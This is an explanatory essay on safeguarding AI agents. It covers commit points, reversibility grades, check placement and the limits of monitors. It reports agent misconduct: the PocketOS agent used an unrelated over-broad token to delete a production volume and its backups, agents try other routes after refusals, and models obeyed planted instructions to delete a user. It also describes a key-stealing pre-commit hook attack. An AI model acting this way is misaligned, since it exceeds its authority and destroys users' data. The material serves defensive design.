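# Which AI agent actions can only be judged safe after they are executed

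## How an agent acts, and when an action becomes final

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a command, query a database or use an outside service. Through these calls, agents delete files, move money, send messages and change live systems, often with nobody watching each step. Whoever puts safeguards around an agent has to decide when to check its actions. Checking before a call means that nothing has happened yet, but the check can use only the request, and the harm from some calls depends on the result. Those calls have to run somewhere before anyone can judge them. This is tolerable as long as someone can still undo the result, so it matters when an action becomes final.

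### The agent loop

The model in an agent produces only text, and the program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a response with no tool request. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

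Anthropic's developer documentation for its agent, Claude Code, describes a short session. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and reruns the tests, which pass. It then writes a one-line report. Of the five tool calls, only the edit was meant to change anything.

The harness can refuse a model's request before executing it. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic notes that the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal stops one call but leaves the task running, so designers should expect some agents to try another way to reach the same goal.

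An agent's closing message comes too late for the user to review changes before they are made. When the user reads that the tests pass, the edits are already on the disk. As Bolin points out, an agent's output includes the changes it makes to the machine, and for a coding agent the code is often the main output.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a subscription company moves its customer records to a new system, and its staff then find 400 customers who seem to appear twice, each with a duplicate account and a second $50 charge. A manager tells an agent to merge the duplicate accounts, refund the double charges, email the customers, and delete the old storage volume, which still holds the records from before the move. With one call per customer for each of the first three tasks, the agent makes 400 merges, 400 refunds totaling $20,000, 400 emails and one deletion. These add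 up to 1,201 calls that change something, not counting reads.

The manager assumes that all 400 pairs are duplicates and that nothing uses the old volume any more. Either assumption could be wrong. A father and son who share a name and an address look like one customer with two accounts, but each of them owed his own $50. A monthly report may still draw its figures from the old volume.

### Effects, conditions and the commit point

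An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own working memory, including a change in what other people know. For example, a customer who has read an email about a refund still knows about the refund even if the email is later deleted.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state by how fully it can be reversed. The agent's context, the transcript the model works from, is data, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. The outside world can be restored only in part, depending on what the agent did to it. Confusing the two can be expensive. If the harness rewinds the agent to a point before the refunds, the customers still have the money, and the agent, with no record of paying them, may pay them again.

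A precondition must hold before an action may run. For a refund, it could be that the ledger shows two $50 charges for the same subscription and no refund so far. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) implements preconditions as small Python functions that check the call's arguments and the current database. A postcondition must hold for the result, or the new state, after the action has run. After two accounts are merged, for example, the surviving account should hold every order from both and no one else's orders. The refund can be checked in advance because the ledger already exists, while the merge check needs the merged account, which exists only after the merge has run on the live database or on a copy.

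The commit point is the moment an effect becomes durable or visible to others and the system can no longer withdraw it automatically. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses commit(s, t) to mean that a side effect s passes this point at time t. The system commits a local change by promoting it to the real workspace, and an outward effect by sending it to a service, a user or a network address. An agent oversteps if it commits an effect that does not satisfy the constraints in force at that time, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.

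The time index in that definition matters because constraints can change between planning and execution. Suppose the manager calls off the refunds at noon, with 150 already paid. The agent had permission for all 400 when it planned them, but a refund that goes out at 12:01 has to satisfy the constraints in force at 12:01.

If the harness runs every call straight away, the four steps of the invented task commit like this:

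| Step | Calls | Effect | Commits when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge accounts | 400 | Two customer records become one | The customer database saves the merge |
| Refund charges | 400 | $50 per customer leaves the company | The payment provider accepts the refund |
| Email customers | 400 | Customers learn of the merge and the refund | The mail server sends the message on |
| Delete old volume | 1 | The old records disappear | The storage provider carries out the deletion |

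This task has 1,201 separate commit points instead of one for the whole task, so an agent that fails halfway leaves some customers with one account and others with two.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines the same boundary in terms of safeguards. It uses "action commit" for the last point at which a system can stop an action without having to compensate for it afterwards, and places that point where the tool call leaves the agent's own system. Chen and colleagues show that the call and the commit can happen at different times. An email tool that passes messages straight to the mail server commits when it is called. If the same tool holds messages in an outbox for ten minutes, the commit comes ten minutes later, which leaves time for somebody to read what the agent wrote. The commit point depends on how the tool is built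 as much as on the action, and a designer can often move it.

### What somebody can still take back

Database researchers met this problem long before language models existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effects behind. Ordinary database updates are "protected" actions, which the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. "Real" actions are those that no system can undo. Gray's examples are cash dispensers and airplane wings and, in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, drilling a hole in a piece of metal. The system should therefore defer real actions, logging what it intends to do and doing it only once the transaction commits.

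One of Gray's examples resembles the situation of an AI agent. A travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer, who then cancels. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the airline and the hotel have each completed their own, which the travel agent cannot abort alone. The travel agent can only run further transactions that offset the earlier ones, which Gray calls "compensating transactions". If no program can offset a transaction, the compensating transaction might simply send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a human.

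An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the prior state. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a second action can offset it, with some loss remaining. It is irreversible if neither restoration nor an acceptable offset is available. Zhai and colleagues give everyday examples. Creating a file is reversible, since the file can be deleted. Sending an email is compensable by a correction, and booking a ticket is compensable by a cancellation with a fee. Settling a payment is irreversible, as is deleting unique data without a backup. They add that a better planner or a more capable model does not make an action easier to undo or offset once the agent has taken it. This follows more from the definitions than from any experiment, but it is relevant to proposals to solve the problem with the next model.

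*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the prior state must be fully recorded, whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The file example is therefore less safe than it seems, because a file on a shared drive fails the last requirement once a client has opened it. Zhai and colleagues ask whether an inverse operation exists, whereas Waghmare and Sufi also ask who can perform it and what has happened in the meantime. Their stricter test is more useful for designing safeguards, because deleting a document doesn't undo the fact that strangers have read it.

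*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command, since reverting a local file does not retract a release. In the invented task, an employee can split a wrongly merged account and restore the database to its earlier state. But if the father has already read his son's invoices, restoring the database does not undo the harm from that.

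Whether an action has committed is a separate question from which of these three classes it belongs to. Once a merge commits, the system can no longer withdraw it by itself, but somebody who has the old records and the right to restore them can still reverse it. An action's class can also change over time. In this task, the last step deletes the records that somebody would need to reverse a bad merge.

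### Where a check can sit

Chen and colleagues sort existing defences into five stages, from hardening the model before it plans anything to recovery and audit after the action takes effect. Tallam counts seven points, four of them before the action commits. Four places matter for an action that the agent has already proposed.

Before a tool call runs, the harness has the tool's name and arguments. Claude Code lets developers attach hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the loop. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook that runs before a tool call can allow the call, deny it, defer it or ask the user, and can also rewrite the arguments. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more selective process with four stages: propose, trigger, check, and commit or revise. Only calls that write something or hand the case over trigger a check. If the check flags a proposal, the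 harness discards it and the model proposes again with temporary feedback, up to a fixed number of revisions.

A check can also review the whole plan before the first call. Tallam considers this the most powerful point for a check, and the one that current harnesses support least explicitly. In the invented task, it is the only early point at which anyone would notice that step four destroys what is needed to repair step one.

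A sandbox can limit which files, system functions and network addresses a command can reach while it runs. It restricts what the command actually attempts, which may differ from what the request suggested. Chen and colleagues observe that this protects the host machine but does not determine which results should be passed on.

Between execution and release, the tool has finished its work, but the result is still in a private copy or an outbox. The merged account or finished email can be checked before anyone else sees it, and can still be discarded. A check after release can use more evidence, including how others have reacted, but it can only start a repair or limit the spread.

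The last two places are easy to confuse because "release" can mean returning a result to the agent or letting an effect reach the world. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a harness that checks after a tool has executed and before the result goes back to the agent. Claude Code has a hook at the same point, which can replace the output that the model reads. Anthropic warns that this changes only what the model sees, and that any files written, commands executed or network requests sent have already taken effect. The same hook therefore runs before the email reaches the world if the tool puts a draft in an outbox, but after it if the tool sends the email.

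A check can make two kinds of error, wherever it is placed. A miss is a harmful action that the check lets through, and a false stop is a harmless action that it refuses or delays.

### Four safeguards

Four safeguards use these places. One is precondition blocking, which refuses an action before it runs if a required condition fails. For instance, the harness would refuse a refund if the ledger showed only one charge.

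A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it to the real system. Waghmare and Sufi include a very small example in their tests, two previews of file edits that left the original bytes unchanged.

Provisional execution with rollback carries out the action, but on a private copy or with outgoing messages on hold. Both are forms of staging. If the check fails, the system returns to the state it recorded beforehand and does not send the messages.

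Post-hoc suppression lets the agent actually carry out the action, then inspects the result and stops it from being used or spread. In the case of the 400 emails, it can't do anything about those that customers have already opened, but it can stop the agent from sending any that remain unsent.

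## Work out whether the harm can be known before execution

Of the four safeguards, only precondition blocking relies entirely on the request and on facts that already exist. Where it suffices, nobody has to run or undo anything. Whether it suffices depends on what could make the action harmful and whether anybody can find that out before execution.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Calling an action safe can mean that the risk was acceptable, given what the person deciding knew or could easily have found out, or that no harm came of it. An action can be safe in one sense but not the other. An agent acts recklessly if it deletes an old storage volume without checking whether any program still reads from it, even if none does. If an engineer first searches three months of access logs, asks the finance team and finds nothing, deleting the volume is a sound decision, but a tax report that runs every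 January may still fail as a result.

If "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, people can judge any action before it runs, even if they conclude that they know too little to go ahead. If it means that no harm actually occurs, every action has to run first. Both definitions treat all actions alike, so a designer needs a test in between. An action has to run before it can be judged safe if the evidence available beforehand leaves its risk too high and running it somewhere would produce the missing evidence.

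There is a similar split in the mathematics of agent safeguards. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses "certified" either for a check that enforces a rule on every possible sequence of actions, provided the facts it relies on are correct, or for a limit on the probability of an unsafe run, under stated statistical assumptions. A limit of 5% still permits five unsafe runs in a hundred, so an unsafe run doesn't prove the certificate wrong. Nor does a harmless run prove that the agent was careful. A team that judges its agent by outcomes alone will count the reckless deletion as a success and may let the agent do it again.

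### What the proposed call leaves out

In the simplest case, the harm depends on data that the action hasn't returned yet. While drafting the refund emails, the agent may query the support database for notes on each customer. The query is the same whether the notes contain "prefers email" or a card number that the customer once pasted into a chat. A rule can limit which tables the agent may read, but checking the rows themselves requires running the query.

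A command's text also doesn't always show what the command will do. A request to run a script called cleanup.py, for example, contains little more than a file name. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, point out that a defence tied to the agent's declared tools does not cover a script that the agent writes and runs. Their main example is a pre-commit hook, a small program that the version-control tool Git runs automatically whenever someone records a change. An outside guide instructs an agent setting up a code repository to install a hook that tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but only when the agent later records a change. Refusing all hooks would break ordinary work, because many projects install them for good reasons. A reviewer who opened the file might spot a crude version, but would have much less to go on if the hook downloaded the rest of its code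 when it ran.

A correct check can go out of date before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies it in agents that operate a web browser. In one of its test cases, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks "buy". In the paper's notation, Bind(a, s) is what the action a refers to in state s. The agent is exposed when the state changes from s_c at the check to s_u at the use, and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). In this case, the click refers to a $500 ticket in s_c and a $700 ticket in s_u.

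Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that pick out a page element by its identifier often coped with pop-ups and shifting layouts, while agents that click at screen coordinates hit the wrong button. Neither design handled changed prices or expired login codes. Their remedy records changes to the page while the model is planning and aborts the action if it finds any. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't eliminate it, because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page. The remedy can also abort a safe action because of an unrelated change to the page.

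These flaws don't require an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (2025) counts changes made by any outside process, and it found a possible flaw in 56 of the 66 benchmark tasks it labelled. The benchmark left out tasks with a single tool call, so the share across all agent work is probably lower. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that three countermeasures together, including fusing separate tools into one, reduced the rate of such flaws in executed runs only from 12% to 8%.

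Other harms come from a combination of steps. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key, which works like a password for programs, then summarises the failures and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. The agent needs to read the logs and is expected to tell the team, but harm arises if the key gets into the summary and then the message. A filter that searches the message for the exact key will miss it if the agent has encoded it or split it up. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking agent behaviour, finds that most existing systems verify single actions, and that no current system reliably extends this to the safety of a whole task at scale.

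The harm can also depend on what people do next. One of the 400 customers may already have asked her bank to reverse the second $50 charge. If the bank agrees a week after the company's refund, she will have been refunded twice. A rehearsal on a copy of the database would not predict this, because the customer records don't show what customers and their banks do outside the company's system.

The agent also reacts, including to the check itself. Ray ran an agent on 389 attack scenarios, with and without a check by a small language model. With one model, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unchecked runs and 5 only in the checked ones. With another, the counts were 29 and 22. An agent may try another way after a refusal, so a team can't work out how well a check will perform by replaying recordings of an unchecked agent. In Ray's simplest proof of this, two agents behave identically when unchecked,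 but after a refusal one stops and the other tries a new violation.

Finally, the call may not show what anyone intended or allowed. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the example delete_user(7731). Nothing in that text is harmful, so the harm depends on whether the authority that action a exercises, auth(a), goes beyond the authority the user granted, A. The agent oversteps when auth(a) ⊄ A. In the example, the request to delete the user came from a retrieved document, which described it as a demonstration for testing. A model trained to reject malicious instructions carried out such requests 78% of the time, although the original model refused the deletion.

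Executing an action, such as deleting the account, does not show whether anyone permitted it. Li and Zhao therefore want a mechanism outside the model to check each action, before it runs, against the permission granted. This works if someone has written that permission down, but Hempel and colleagues observe that users can rarely specify their intent fully in advance. The manager who asked for duplicate accounts to be merged, for example, never defined a duplicate.

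### What nobody could know, and what the check never received

Chen and colleagues give a general argument that covers most of these cases. They write H for the full history of a task, meaning everything the agent read, decided and did, and everything that followed. A check M receives only part of this history, a projection π_M(H). If H breaks a rule and another history H′ is harmless, but π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then M can't reliably distinguish the two.

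In the invented task, accounts 118 and 305 have the same surname, initial and address. In history H they belong to a father and son, and in H′ to one man who signed up twice. A check that receives only the names and the address gets identical input in both histories, so it must return the same answer. Allowing the merge would combine the father's account with his son's in H (a miss), and refusing it would leave the one man with two accounts in H′ (a false stop). Choosing at random would only divide the errors between these two kinds, and a more capable model with the same input would do no better. Adding dates of birth to the input would let the check tell the two histories apart.

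Ray quantifies the same idea. If a check receives information I and the designer tolerates a miss rate of β, the lowest rate of false stops that any rule using only I can achieve is roc_I(β). A committee of models that all receive only I cannot go below it either. Richer information never raises this minimum and may lower it. The result holds for a single decision that does not affect later ones.

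A small experiment by Ray shows how much the missing information can matter. It used 123 pairs of actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The two actions in a pair were identical to the last character, and so were the instructions behind them. The only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from tool output, which an attacker might have written. A judge that is given only the action can do no better than chance. When also given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in about 97% of pairs, a model with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion stayed at chance. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result still qualifies Li and Zhao's claim that authority is absent from what a model reads. The harness can include that information, and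 a capable enough model can then use it.

Many harms that seem impossible to foresee could therefore have been foreseen by a check with access to more information. The date of birth, the source of an instruction, the contents of an earlier log file and the list of programs that read from a volume all exist before the agent acts, but somebody has to fetch them. A bank's decision next week and the price a website will show in three seconds can't be fetched because they don't exist yet. A script is an intermediate case because its code already exists, but working out what it will do may take more work than running it in isolation.

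One mistake is to treat a missing fact as unknowable, such as by letting 400 merges run and watching for complaints when a database lookup could supply the fact. The opposite mistake is to keep adding rules and models to a check whose input cannot separate good actions from bad. Ray's experiments include a similar case. A check by a 3-billion-parameter model reduced successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

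### Rules that a gate can enforce

Even with complete information about the past, a mechanism that must allow or refuse each action immediately cannot enforce some rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties, a technical term that is narrower than either everyday meaning of "safe". A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is a step i such that every continuation of the first i steps, σ[..i], also breaks it.

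"Send no message after reading a file" is such a rule. The monitor needs two states, one for before any file has been read and one for after, and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. A daily spending cap works the same way, with a running total instead of two states. "Never refund the same charge twice" is also such a rule, so it is a good candidate for blocking.

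"Whoever pays for a service must receive it" is not a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver, so the run never reaches a step where the violation is beyond repair. Schneider's monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the program is halted. Blocking an action is therefore not a safe default when there is a duty to act. If the company has promised refunds within ten days, a check that blocks all 400 refunds breaks that promise for each one.

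Schneider also shows that these monitors cannot enforce rules about leaking information, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. For example, an agent that answers "I can't discuss that account" only when the account exists reveals that it exists. Checks after execution have the same problem, since a reviewer who sees only that reply will find nothing wrong with it. To detect the leak, they would have to compare it with the reply to a made-up account number.

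*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a less restricted monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without halting the program and insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold an action back and release it later. Its output must obey the rule, and a run that already obeyed the rule must keep its meaning. The paper proves that, under those terms, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can test on a finite run. It holds all actions until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, then releases them.

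In their example, a customer at a market takes apples, take(n), and pays for them, pay(n), in either order. If the customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only allow or halt has no good response, because halting may ruin an honest purchase and allowing may permit a theft. The edit automaton releases the two actions together or not at all.

Edit automata get all of this extra power from delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues also proved that if the monitor must release each permitted action before considering the next one, and the program may attempt actions in any order, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, just like Schneider's monitors. Ray applies the result to agents, using the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must decide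 before an irreversible payment cannot enforce it without also blocking legitimate payments.

Holding an action doesn't work when the agent is waiting for a confirmation that only execution can produce. A held payment, for example, will never produce the payment provider's receipt, so an agent that needs the receipt first will wait forever. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues treat web requests whose reply the agent needs as a separate case, to be decided on before they are sent. A delay also helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may fail when the rule depends on a fact hidden from it. Holding the merge of the father's and son's accounts for an hour helps only if someone looks up their dates of birth during that time.

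### Reading a program before it runs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as deleting customer records, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a script runs a harmless program P and then deletes the records. The script deletes them only if P eventually finishes. A perfect detector of deleting scripts could therefore determine whether any such P finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

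Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but not methods that are right about some. The effect of a command to delete a named volume, for example, is easy to see before it runs. A checker can also refuse every script it fails to prove harmless, though it may block some harmless scripts too. Or the designer can give the agent a refund tool that accepts a customer number and at most $50, instead of scripts. Schneider mentions proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy, and a machine checks the proof before the program starts. If the proof holds, no monitor has to watch the program for violations of that policy.

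This works less well for agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that methods which analyse a plan before deployment give sound guarantees only for finite workflows specified in advance. Techniques that explore every possible state of a system face too many states at realistic sizes. Run-time monitors are more practical, but their guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. Letting an agent write its own commands and scripts removes much of what makes prior analysis possible, so checks must come later.

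Ray proves that no general method can determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything if the rule language includes two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Such a method does exist for a more restricted language, which can still express spending caps and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

### Harms that nobody listed

All these results assume that somebody has written down what counts as harm. Before language-model agents were common, researchers working on robots and game-playing agents studied cases where nobody had, under the name of negative side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines these as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. A self-driving car tested for yielding to pedestrians may still drive through a puddle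 and soak them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in, a problem that emerged only once people in Asia were using the machines.

They give three reasons why a system may lack such knowledge in advance: side effects are hard to identify beforehand, the place of use differs from the place of testing, and people's preferences vary and are hard to describe exactly. They also classify side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the action always causes the effect or only sometimes does), observability, and exclusivity (whether the effect prevents the system from finishing its task). The last two matter most for when the harm can be known. A side effect that doesn't stop the agent from finishing its task is hard to identify at the design stage, and the agent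 will report success. Even if the agent detects the effect, it may not recognize it as harmful. For example, a robot's camera may record a scratch the robot made on a wall, but nothing in its program marks scratches as bad.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) used a simple grid game to test whether agents cause harmful side effects. The agent earns points for creating some patterns of cells and removing others. Neutral patterns nearby earn nothing and are easy to destroy. The researchers didn't penalize agents for destroying them, because real tasks have more possible side effects than anyone can list. The trained agents scored well but did a great deal of damage to the neutral patterns.

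The damage was hard to measure even after the agent had acted. The game's patterns change on their own, so Wainwright and Eckersley compared the final board with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. They could run that alternative because it was a game. A company that receives 30 complaints in the week after its refund emails can't rerun the week without the emails, so it has to estimate how many complaints would have come anyway. The timing of the check also matters. Some patterns in the game grow back after a disturbance and others never do, but the agent's immediate effect on both looks much the same, so a check right after the action can miss harm that only shows later.

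These systems had far less general knowledge than a current language model, which could probably name the puddle if asked. Asking a model to list what might go wrong takes little effort and is worth doing, but there is no way to tell whether the longer list it produces is complete.

### Questions for each action

For any proposed action, a designer can ask:

1. What harm could follow, and which fact decides whether it does?
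2. Does that fact exist before the action runs, and who has it?
3. Can it change before the action takes effect?
4. Does it concern this call alone, or also earlier and later steps?
5. If the fact does not exist yet, would running the action on a copy produce it, or does it depend on people and systems outside?

Applied to the invented task, the questions split every step into a part that someone can settle beforehand and a part that has to wait:

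| Step | Can be settled beforehand | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Merge accounts | Whether both accounts belong to one person | Whether the merged account holds all the right orders |
| Refund charges | Whether the customer paid twice for one subscription and has had no refund | Whether the bank also returns the money later |
| Email customers | Whether the text and the address are right | How customers respond |
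| Delete old volume | Which programs have read from it recently | Whether the merges came out right, and whether a rarely used program still needs it |

Testing the merges on a copy of the database is enough. The refund check has to happen at the moment of payment, because a colleague could refund a customer by hand while the agent works through the list. A copy can't show how customers will respond to the email, so the company can only judge the risk from what it knows and perhaps send a few emails before the rest.

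A check on the deletion call alone would pass it at any point in the task, because the command contains nothing about the 400 merges before it. The deletion should wait until somebody has inspected the merged accounts, even though it looks like the simplest of the 1,201 calls, with one target and an obvious effect.

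## Establish how far each action can be undone

When the fact that determines whether an action is harmful doesn't exist yet, someone has to either let the action run or give it up. Merging accounts in a live database is much less risky if an employee can split them again within a few hours. Before letting an agent act on incomplete evidence, a designer needs to know how far each action can be undone.

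### Five grades

An action can be undone exactly only if the prior state was recorded, an actor has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log of old customer records, for example, guarantees only the first condition.

Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes based on these requirements. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

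| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
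| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or offsets the effect | Never without explicit authorization | 115 |

R2 matches "compensable" as used so far, and R4 matches "irreversible". Reversible actions can be R1 or R3, depending on who has to restore the old state. If an administrator can restore a deleted volume but the agent that deleted it can't, the deletion is reversible but R3 for the agent. *POLAR* (2026) also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, giving it a score instead of a yes or no.

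The classes don't measure severity. Sending a newsletter to 400 subscribers is R4 but usually harmless, and a compensable mistake can still be very expensive. The counts in the table also don't show how often agents take irreversible actions, since an agent may never use most of the tools. The counts are based on draft labels, which the researchers drew up with help from AI.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

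A call's class depends on its arguments as well as on the tool. For example, a file editor rewrites the file unless its preview option is on. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a base class for its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A call with several effects takes the class of the one that is hardest to undo.

A lowering rule should describe a narrow form of call that someone has good reason to consider safe. It isn't enough that a call contains no dangerous word. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also call a stored function that changes data. If a company had a function named close_account, the query SELECT close_account(118) would pass a rule that checked only the first word.

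A call that matches no record gets R4. This causes false stops because many unfamiliar calls are harmless, but the opposite default would let an agent delete a database through a tool nobody had graded yet.

A team can also lower an action's class by saving the prior state before the call. It has to declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The original class applies unless the harness confirms the copy before the call. A copy of a private file can't lower the class of a payment, and nothing lowers the class of a disclosure.

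### How far to trust the grades

MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them. No hint covers a booking that someone can cancel for a fee, so the translation never produces R2. For ten tools, the hints implied no effect where the registry listed R4.

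The registry isn't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, the only class of changes that the suggested policy lets an agent make without asking or drawing on an agreed budget. Sufi kept one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

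This review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Some of the differences come from assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. The answers vary between companies, so a team that adopts a published registry should check its R1 entries first.

The researchers also ran 738 checks of whether their software applies the rules correctly, and it passed them all. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so passing is not evidence that the rules themselves are right.

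To estimate the effect on an agent's work, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 949 of the runs, the agent had encountered instructions planted by an attacker. They compared a simple policy, which asked for approval before every call that writes, with one that used the classes and tracked the session. Once the agent had read any data, the second policy raised to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list.

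In 29 runs, the researchers could tie a successful attack to a particular call. The session policy would have required approval for that call in all 29 runs, and the simple policy in 18. They differ because the session policy treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can write a secret into the address it requests. Without that assumption, the session policy would also have required approval in only 18.

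The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session policy produced 1,904 requests and the simple policy 1,895. Of these runs, 770 had originally succeeded, but only 119 of those would have finished without an interruption. Saving a copy before each eligible file change would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

The comparison leaves out 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a call, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. The comparison gives a good reason to be suspicious of web requests, but it doesn't establish that grading actions reduces harm in a live system.

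### Restoring the old state can erase new work

Undoing an action can itself cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, followed in some tests by a colleague's edit. When the colleague had edited the file, restoring the saved copy of the whole file always removed that work along with the agent's mistake. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The merge removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, but it stopped and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line.

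Undoing a commit, a change recorded in Git, went wrong in a different way. The tested command removes the latest commit from the branch. When a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. The time-of-check to time-of-use problem therefore also occurs in the undo step, because the latest commit can change before somebody runs the command.

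In a test with the SQLite database, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact starting state, but also deleted the new row. The deletion would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check that compared only the first and last states. A proper test must confirm both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work remains.

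A conditional undo can avoid overwriting later edits. If an agent changes the phone number in account 118 from one ending in 20 to one ending in 75, the undo should restore the old number only if the record still contains the new one. In the experiments, this kind of undo worked when later edits had changed only other rows. When someone had changed the same row, it did nothing and the newer value survived.

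Even closing a browser tab varies in how far it can be undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. The researchers controlled Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

All these cases were chosen to test particular claims, and none included a later edit made at the same time as a rollback. The tests therefore can't give a success rate for recovery in real use. They can still disprove a universal claim, as the Git results do for the claim that a commit can always be restored.

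### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a car rental software company, kept its production database on a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch in April 2026 and tried to fix it by deleting the volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

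Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent sent one authenticated request to Railway's API, its interface for programs, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume from the web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API call also triggered deletion of the backups, which then appeared unavailable to the customer.

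A designer could have graded this API call R4 beforehand by reading its documentation. Earlier that month, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same call and reported it in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A harness would have had more trouble recognising the call, because the agent sent it with curl, a general command for web requests. A classifier that covers only named tools would have no entry for the call, so the R4 default is useful here.

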